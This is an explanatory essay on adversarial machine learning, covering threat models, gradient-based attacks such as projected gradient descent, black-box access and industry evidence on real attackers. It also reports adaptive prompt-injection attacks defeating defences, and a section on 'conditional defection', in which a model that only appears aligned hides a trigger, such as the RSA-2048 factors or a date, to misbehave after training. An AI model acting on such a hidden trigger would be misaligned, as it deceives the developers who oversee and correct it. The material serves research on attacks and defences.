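# Realistic threat models and tractable attack design in adversarial machine learning

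## How attacks on machine learning are specified and built

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines these as inputs designed specifically to force a system to produce erroneous outputs. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier misclassifies it. Other adversarial examples include a malicious program rearranged to get past a virus scanner and a request worded so that a chatbot complies with something its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers can also alter the data on which a model trains, which is called poisoning.

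In its taxonomy of the field, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could compute adversarial examples for linear models and neural networks by gradient optimisation, the same family of methods used to train the networks. Most of the field's standard tools are based on that discovery.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

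Whether an attack works or a system is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants (the goal), knows about the system (the knowledge) and can do to it (the capability). Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence holds is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer. In malware detection, attackers only care about getting malicious programs classified as harmless, since they gain little from the reverse error.

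A threat model must limit the attacker's capability, because an attacker who could do anything could replace the photograph with a different one. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. The most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Where each input feature is either present or absent, counting the changed features makes more sense. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, but the altered program must still carry out its malicious function.

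Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches its stated goal. This rate depends on the whole threat model, not only on the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of a probability that is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. A rate that counts the best of many tries and a rate that counts a single try estimate different quantities, so comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

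Some reported robustness values are impossible whatever the method. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend running checks of this kind routinely. Another check is whether the success rate falls as the budget grows, which means the attack is faulty.

### The standard attack problem

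Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker adds. A loss function L gives a number that is small when the model's output agrees with y and large when it does not; training consists of making it small. The attacker wants the opposite:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For a targeted attack, one minimises the loss with respect to the label that the attacker wants instead.

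Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this maximisation inside a second problem, in which the defender chooses the model's parameters to minimise the average loss when the attacker makes the worst change to each input that the budget permits. If the true maximum is small for a given input, no permitted change to that input fools the model. Computing the true maximum is usually infeasible for a large network, so an attack instead finds some δ with a high loss, which gives only a lower bound on that maximum. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

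A linear model shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker can change each value by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the best attack changes every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the shift is 150,528 times εm. The attacker needs the right sign for every change, because random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift from random changes is about the square root of n times εm, or 388 times εm, which is nearly four hundred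 times less.

Over a short distance, a linear function often approximates a neural network's loss well enough to design an attack. The weights of that function are the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, meaning how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, changing each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

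### Projected gradient descent

One step relies on the linear approximation over the whole budget, where it may be poor. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. In the ℓ∞ version it runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
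4. Project back into the allowed set: any coordinate that has strayed further than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with Π for the projection and S for the set of allowed changes, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π₍ₓ₊S₎ (xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where the gradient is the one at the current point xᵗ. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" survives because climbing L is the same as descending −L.) Take a pixel with value 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If its gradient stays positive and the search starts at x, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and a fifth step to 110 brings it back to 108. If the sign later flips because other pixels have changed, it starts to come down again.

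An attack that only climbs the loss of a deep network could stop on a low peak, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The searches ended on many peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better.

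Carlini and colleagues write that each attack rests on assumptions about the model, so the best attack on one model may do badly on another. They report that white-box attacks on common image benchmarks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they also cite a case that needed a million.

### Why one backward pass is enough

Every step of the method needs the gradient, which has one number for each of the 150,528 input values in the picture above. Backpropagation, also called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, computes the gradient while avoiding nearly all the work of estimating these numbers one at a time. That would mean changing each input value slightly and running the model again to see how the loss changes, with one extra run per value.

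A model is a long chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, whose derivatives are easy to write down. On the forward pass, the computer evaluates the operations in order and keeps the intermediate results. On the backward pass, it works from the loss back to the inputs, computing how sensitive the loss is to each intermediate value. It finds each sensitivity by multiplying those it has already computed by the derivatives of the operations that use the value, then adding the results.

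The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, at a rate of 2, and through the sine, at a rate of about −0.28, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is about 1.72. One backward sweep computes both derivatives. One sweep would also be enough for a function with 150,528 inputs, because it crosses each link between operations once, regardless of the number of inputs.

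The backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function alone. In a timing test with 50 variables, reported in the survey's table, it took just under 2 times as long as evaluating the function, while nudging took almost 29 times as long, a figure that grows with the number of variables. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a study of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov, that running the function gives one number, while computing the gradient gives n numbers for about the same work. The backward method needs more memory, however, because it has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

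Training uses backpropagation to compute how each of the model's parameters affects the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes how the input affects the loss instead, so the software used to train a network can also be used to attack it, with almost no modification. However, backpropagation requires access to the chain of operations that produces the loss. Gasnikov and colleagues note that it can't be used when a function's values come from a physical measurement or someone else's software package. An outsider attacking a model behind a company's web service has the same problem and must search without exact gradients, which is usually much less efficient.

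### Four kinds of access

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the target model, and this knowledge determines which algorithms the attacker can use. Researchers commonly distinguish white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, from black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. Black-box access comes in several grades.

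White-box access gives an attacker the most information. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of someone who downloads a publicly released model. Under score access, the next level down, each reply includes probabilities or other numerical outputs. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) cites Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns confidence scores for a few likely labels when a user submits a picture. An attacker can use the scores to tell whether a change has helped a little, even when the answer stays the same. Label-only access provides no scores, as with a face-recognition system that reports only "match" or "mismatch".

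The attacker with the least access cannot query the target model at all. For example, a malware author may have no way to test a program on the victim's scanner beforehand. Such an attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means building or downloading a surrogate model, computing an attack on it and hoping that the result also fools the target.

For language models, score access means seeing the numerical score of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and label-only access means seeing only the finished text.

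Black-box attackers also differ in their query budget, the number of inputs they may submit. A service may limit the rate of requests or charge for each one, and a burst of odd inputs may raise suspicion. The budget is independent of how much each reply reveals. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, which the attacker can query without limit but without seeing its parameters.

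### Static and adaptive attacks

Knowing a model's parameters is also different from knowing its defences. A static attack is fixed in advance. Examples include a list of prompts that worked on another chatbot and a published algorithm run with default settings. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

Gradient masking shows the difference between static and adaptive attacks. Some defences distort a model's gradients so that they no longer lead projected gradient descent to inputs that fool the model. A static attack then fails and the defence looks strong, even though those inputs still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can change the loss function, or ignore the masked gradients and work from the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign when an attack without gradients succeeds where one with gradients has failed,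 because extra information should never make an attack weaker.

Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* therefore objects to calling attackers with this knowledge "adaptive", and gives a label, "naïve", only to attackers who lack it.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read while working for someone else. A benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The search rewrote text and kept the versions that scored well. It didn't need gradients,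 so an attack can be fully adaptive without white-box access.

### The easiest attacker to simulate

The attacker in the standard problem knows every model parameter, sets each pixel independently and runs as many steps as the search requires. These assumptions make the attack easy to compute, but few of them describe an outsider attacking a working product. NIST justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) goes further, calling white-box attacks on network intrusion detectors unrealistic because outsiders cannot see inside a deployed detector. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, likewise finds that typically only a company's own teams have this inside knowledge, unless the model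 is openly released.

Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation threat models are "highly limited" and match real threats imperfectly. They defend these models by judging, without proof, that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The attacker who is easiest to simulate is seldom the one a deployed system faces. It is an open question how much researchers can learn about real attackers by studying easily simulated ones, or whether they can simulate real attackers directly with the resources they have.

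## What makes a threat model realistic

A threat model is realistic if it describes an attacker who exists or plausibly could exist. The attacker needs a motive, the access that the model grants, and the skill, equipment and time to use that access. The attack must also be worth the money and effort compared with other ways of getting what they want. Researchers mostly argue about access, but a threat model can get the access right and still be unrealistic because anyone with that access would do something simpler.

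Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, found both faults in a published attack on software that detects hospital staff snooping in patients' records. In the attack, a doctor or nurse opens extra records so that the software does not flag the one they are after. The attacker knows the software's parameters and at least part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the IT department would normally run such software, so a nurse who asked for access to it would already look suspicious. They calculate that even the version with partial knowledge needs about 24,700 entries from a week's log, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. Staff also notice some of what their colleagues open, but hardly enough to make up the difference. Someone in the IT department might have all this information but could bypass the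 software altogether.

### Weaker is not always more realistic

Taking powers away from an attacker can make a threat model more realistic, since real attackers often lack powers that researchers grant them, but it can also make the model less realistic. One attacker is stronger than another if they can do everything the other can and more. An attacker who may only make subtle changes to a stop sign is therefore weaker than one who may do anything to it, but also less realistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on a real car.

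Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a researcher who allows the attacker very little knowledge and access may have to compensate with a very sophisticated strategy, which is unrealistic if a simple one would achieve the same goal.

### Small changes and real motives

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from the attacker's situation. They sorted attackers into five classes by what each attacker may submit to the model.

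| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can tell it from the original | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
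| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular kind of content or does a particular job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An attacker who makes an indistinguishable or content-preserving change starts from an input they did not choose. In the remaining classes, the attacker can build an input from scratch, as spammers do when they design an image to get an advertisement past a filter. How obvious an attack can be depends on what the people who see it want. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the filter to fail, so they will put up with obvious cropping, whereas guards would stop someone in an obvious mask.

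Most defence papers of the time did not fit any of these classes exactly. In well over fifty of them, the attacker received a random input from the dataset and could change it by at most ε, as in the standard attack problem. The closest class is indistinguishable changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make them. Subtlety often helps attackers because it gives deniability or delays discovery, but an attacker who could not find a subtle change would settle for a visible one.

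The scenarios that papers used to justify small changes were also unrealistic. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines would rather obscure the number plate in a way that also defeats a human reviewer. A forger who gets a machine to misread the amount on a cheque gives the bank a reason to reverse the payment sooner, once a teller sees that the amount doesn't match the image. A perturbation budget is a poor measure of subtlety as well. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

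Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well robustness to small changes protects against other attackers. They took the defended classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They dropped the budget and required only that the digit stay legible. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero by altering background pixels as much as they liked. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well. That attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

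An attacker can submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they increase the number of errors on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others on this point and argues that in security the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models.

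How to balance ordinary errors against errors under attack depends partly on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A threat model that accurately describes a real attacker can therefore still lead to a bad decision if that attacker is rare.

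Gilmer and colleagues' complaint applies only to defence papers that claim a security benefit. They exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and accept that small changes may be worth studying for other reasons. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the small-change problem as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the solutions did not seem to do so.

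The toy problem has stayed popular anyway. *Position* (2025), a paper on why guarantees against small changes do not yet make a model secure, gives three reasons, none of which is that attackers behave as the problem assumes. The problem applies to many kinds of system, fits researchers' ideas about what people and machines can perceive, and makes attacks easy to construct.

### Evidence from companies under attack

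Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, looked at what attackers do in practice. Their first case study is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers, whereas researchers often model a spam filter as a single classifier that outputs "block" or "allow". The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, and it contains the deep learning models that researchers typically attack.

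A spammer must get past all four layers. Sending many queries in a short time triggers the first, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post may also get different responses at different times, so the spammer learns less than an attacker with label-only access normally would.

The second case study concerns a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, among pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, the detector marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the paper's authors went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. They traced the 100 to simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping the image (20).

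The authors think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages, though they admit they cannot prove it. The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently judged harmless. Pages made by anyone who used gradients well would therefore be missing from the sample.

For the third case study, the organisers of a 2021 competition supplied their records. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, which used 320, had two members and made its last submission on day 42, after watching its rivals' scores. The contestant who used 608 worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners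 relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, while the team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its attack. Query counts therefore left out much of the time and expertise the attacks required. The competition also rewarded saving queries for its own sake, which a real phisher would do only if queries were expensive or risky.

The study then compares these cases with research by reviewing 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran experiments on images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs. The papers also used basic terms inconsistently. A white-box attacker knows the training data in some papers but not in others, and one paper used "gray-box" for an attacker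 that was called "white-box" in another. More encouragingly, a growing number of papers limited the attacker's knowledge or query budget.

Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations. Threat models should cover the whole system, not just the model inside it, and should estimate costs for both attacker and defender. Companies and universities should work together more closely. Researchers should publish their code, and others should learn from the mistakes they find in it rather than assign blame. They still consider research on attackers with perfect knowledge legitimate. The gap they described has lasted, and the user studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) were still meant to bridge it.

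### What outsiders can reach

Case studies cannot show how common each kind of access is. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what third parties could access. The shares below exclude people who gave other answers or none.

| | Third parties have access | No access |
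|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

A white-box attack on a deployed model requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents gave third parties both, while 34.6% met the conditions for a black-box attack. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs, so an attacker would get no feedback.

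Query limits tended towards the extremes. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, but eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed that many. Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for attacks with fewer than 100 queries.

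This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because an attack also works under any limit higher than the number of queries it needs. Adding up the survey's figures shows that an attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of respondents. Cutting it to 100 queries would raise the share only to 29%, but going well below 100 could bring in the respondents with the tightest limits and raise it to as much as 44%. Grosse and colleagues also prefer small budgets because a company can easily start limiting queries, so an attack that depends on unlimited access may soon stop working.

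For poisoning, they recommend studying attackers who can alter less than 10% of the training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 altered between 10% and 30%, and the other three altered more. Among the practitioners, 30.3% took no training data from public sources and 20.4% took less than 10%. Public sources matter because an attacker who cannot alter a company's dataset directly might still alter a website from which the company collects data.

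The survey measured access but not motive, so a system that is open to everyone may be one nobody wants to attack. The answers are also self-reported, come mostly from Europe and North America, and date from 2023. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey's figures are a poor guide to chatbots.

### When realism makes the attacker stronger

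Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what an attacker can do. But in some cases a realistic attacker can do more than is assumed in the standard threat models.

The clearest case is a model whose parameters anyone can download, because everyone then has white-box access and can run as many private queries as their computer allows. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with public source code, which researchers have successfully attacked. A public model can also expose private ones. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can study a model similar to the target even though the company keeps its own version secret.

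Attackers can also get access through leaks or by paying for it. Eykholt and colleagues describe a badly configured server at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, that exposed credentials an outsider could have used to download information about its model. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, conclude that the most realistic attacker on a company's network knows only some of what the detector measures and gets no feedback from it. But if the company uses a commercial detector, the attacker could buy a copy and query it without limit. The attacker would have to find out which product the company uses, pay for it and imitate the company's network, so the authors expect this only from skilled and highly motivated attackers.

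Making a threat model realistic can also mean removing limits on the input. In 2018, two fraudsters in China made lifelike fake images of people from photographs and fed them straight into a face-recognition system, using a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They could apparently try as often as they liked. The identities they created helped a shell company issue fake tax invoices. A perturbation budget doesn't apply to this attack, because the fraudsters had no reason to keep their images close to any particular original. Of the four documented cases that Eykholt and colleagues discuss in detail, this is the only one in which the attackers were criminals rather than security researchers.

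Finally, an attacker may be able to choose the victim or the starting point. Success rates usually average over random inputs, but many attackers need to succeed only once. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people, all banned from a building, who want to get any one member past a face-recognition camera. If each has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one person in a group of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they could test their disguises beforehand, they would send whoever did best. Similarly, an attacker who does not care which company they rob can look for one that allows unlimited queries.

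### Attackers who do not exist yet

One objection to judging threat models by known attackers is that future attackers may be different. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful future adversaries. Attackers' current methods also depend on the defences they face. Phishers blur logos because it works, and a detector that could read blurred logos would give them a reason to try a harder method.

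Costs can change too. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues record, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale marks, not computing an adversarial example. If AI agents take over that engineering, attacks that made no economic sense in 2022 may become worthwhile.

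For these reasons, a definition of realism has to include plausible attackers as well as existing ones. But almost any attacker can be made to sound plausible. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to consider hypothetical threats but favour those with some basis in the real world, and to give at least one convincing example for each threat model they study for security reasons. For a future attacker, researchers would have to explain what will give that person the access or motive they lack today, and why they would not then have an easier option. Someone who waits for a company to publish its model passes this test, but the nurse who knows the detector's parameters does not.

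Some researchers study the strongest possible attacker without describing who it might be in practice. They argue that a defence that stops this attacker will stop every weaker one, and that argument does not require the attacker to be realistic.

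## What makes an attack tractable, and why realism is thought to work against it

A researcher who has chosen a threat model still has to find an attack that fits it. An attack is tractable if someone can devise it and carry it out with the resources they have. Tractability has at least five requirements, and an attack can meet some but not others.

### Five senses of tractability

An attacker can search rather than guess only if they can tell which of two failed attempts came closer to the goal. In the standard attack problem, the loss function measures this. A combination lock gives no such measure, because every wrong combination leaves it shut. For some goals, even checking success is hard to automate. An attacker may want a change that nobody will notice, for example, but there is no formula for what people notice. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) describes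 human-like perception as a problem without an established mathematical framework and treats the usual distance measures as approximations to it. A "harmful" answer from a chatbot is no easier to define than a noticeable change.

The search must also be computationally feasible, and the attacker must be able to make enough queries. These requirements are independent. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the kind of data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the examples on which the model trained. They count the queries this attacker needs to cause half as many errors as someone who knew the model exactly. For example, if permitted changes could make the model wrong on 40% of inputs, the attacker has to reach 20%. Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker needs queries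 because they still lack information about the model. If they also had the training examples, and training involved no randomness, they could rebuild the model and would need no queries.

Design effort, the human or AI work of devising the attack, is a separate requirement. The winners of the 2021 phishing competition used few queries but took weeks to finish. Criminals can reuse a method without repeating this work, but a researcher who evaluates defences must repeat it for each defence that needs its own adaptive attack.

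Finally, a researcher wants to learn something from a failed search. If the search tried every permitted input, its failure proves that no attack exists. Projected gradient descent tries only a tiny part of the permitted set, so its failure is strong evidence only if there was good reason to expect it to find an attack if one existed. Criminals care much less about this, since they can give up and try another target.

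It is easier to show that an attack works than to show that no attack does. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness through a game. A challenger trains a model, draws a fresh input and gives it to the attacker with its correct label. The attacker can query the model and draw more examples, and wins by altering the input, within the perturbation budget, so that the model gets it wrong. If the challenger's part takes a reasonable amount of computation, anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by winning noticeably more often than the defender's stated error rate allows. An attacker who doesn't win that often hasn't shown that other attackers would also fail.

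### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

Whether an attack exists depends only on the model and the threat model, but finding it also depends on the attacker's methods and computing power. Garg and colleagues proved that an attack can exist and still be very hard to find. They took the idea from cryptography, where an attacker with unlimited computing power could break most encryption by trying every key, but no real attacker has the time.

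Their construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool, and adds digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which signs messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, nobody can sign a new message in a reasonable time. The construction works as follows:

1. For each input x, the process that produces the data generates a fresh pair of keys and signs x with the private key.
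2. It attaches the signature and the public key to x. The public key is in an error-correcting code, so it stays readable even if many of its bits change.
3. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the old classifier's answer. If not, it reports tampering.

An attacker who alters x needs a valid signature for the altered version and cannot make one without the private key. Generating a new pair of keys doesn't help, because replacing the public key would take more changes than the budget allows. Garg and colleagues consider attackers limited to polynomial time, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the signatures are secure, these attackers' success rate is essentially no higher than the old classifier's ordinary error rate, even when they can change a constant fraction of the input's bits.

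An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until it finds a valid one. The signatures are short, so the attacker has to change only slightly more bits than it would to attack the old classifier. Adversarial examples therefore still exist close to the original inputs, and they are at least as common as before.

A classifier that reads traffic signs in real time has to give some answer even when it detects tampering. Garg and colleagues built another example for this situation, with two possible answers. Polynomial-time attackers cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited computation can make the classifier wrong about half the time, no better than chance.

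These tasks are contrived, since photographs do not usually come with signatures. Garg and colleagues left open whether a practical task such as image classification could have a similar gap. Ordinary image classifiers do not seem to have one, given how easily gradient methods fool them. The paper also proves that such a gap requires hard problems. If the gap exists and the data are easy to generate, it is possible to produce logical formulas that almost certainly have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

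For some kinds of data, attackers can efficiently find the adversarial examples that exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, considered inputs made of n statistically independent parts and a model that already makes errors at some constant rate. They proved that a polynomial-time attacker can make the model wrong almost every time by changing a number of parts that grows only as the square root of n. For a million parts, the square root is 1,000, or 0.1% of the input, though the theorem also allows a constant multiple of this. The attacker needs no gradients, only the ability to query the model, look up correct labels and draw more examples. This result is compatible with the signature construction because the signature depends on x, so the parts of that input are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph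 are not independent either, so the theorem does not establish whether such attacks are tractable for images.

Computational limits can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) showed that for some tasks a robust classifier exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it, but finding it is intractable for a broad class of learning algorithms. Garg and colleagues combined results of this kind with their own to construct a task where an attacker with unlimited computation can fool any classifier that an efficient learning algorithm produces, yet there is a classifier that polynomial-time attackers cannot fool.

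### A trigger that nobody can produce

A thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows how an input that causes bad behaviour can exist but be too hard to find, even for an attacker who knows everything about the model. Developers want a model that never misbehaves, so they have an adversary search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Suppose the model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. The number is the product of two primes, and nobody has publicly factored it.

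The adversary may read every parameter, understand exactly what triggers the bad behaviour and submit any text. It can check a guess with one multiplication, but it can't produce the triggering input without factoring the number, so training never removes the behaviour. If someone publishes the factors after the model's release, the model may come across them and misbehave.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) credits the example to Christiano and treats it as a case of "conditional defection". A model that only appears to share its developers' aims would have reason to misbehave only after training, so it would need a way to tell whether training had ended. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work. Hubinger also suggests the date, which would differ between training and use. However, anyone can type a false date, so the model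 would need evidence that is harder to fake.

For RSA-2048, the adversary can at least prove that a triggering input exists, because the number is known not to be prime. Hubinger points out that even this may be impossible for other conditions. A model's trigger could be a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it.

A trigger can also become easier to find without changing, because whether an attack is feasible depends on current methods and computers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a smaller number from the same challenge as RSA-2048. RSA-2048 remained out of reach for conventional computers. In November, AI agents had found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, but 2048-bit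 keys were still secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). At the end of that month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for it.

Christiano's model is imaginary, but people can build networks that are hard to search even with full access. The trading firm Jane Street published one as a puzzle, with all its weights. According to Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the network outputs 0 for almost all inputs, and its designers were not sure that anyone could solve the puzzle. Wherever the output stays at 0, the gradient is also 0 and gives no direction to search in. An attacker with white-box access can therefore compute gradients but may not be able to use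 them to guide the search.

Hubinger's post develops a remedy in which the adversary only has to describe a bad input, not produce it. ARC, an alignment research organisation that Christiano founded, hopes to go further by estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model's internal structure, without any examples of such a failure.

### The argument for a conflict

The argument that realism works against tractability has five steps:

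1. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and can change less, than the attackers whom researchers study.
2. Less knowledge removes the signals that efficient searches use, above all gradients.
3. Less freedom replaces simple constraints, such as a limit on each pixel, with constraints that are hard to search under, such as the requirement that an altered program still works.
4. Researchers can study only the attacks they can find.
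5. More realistic threat models therefore yield attacks that are weaker or more costly, and a failed attack shows less.

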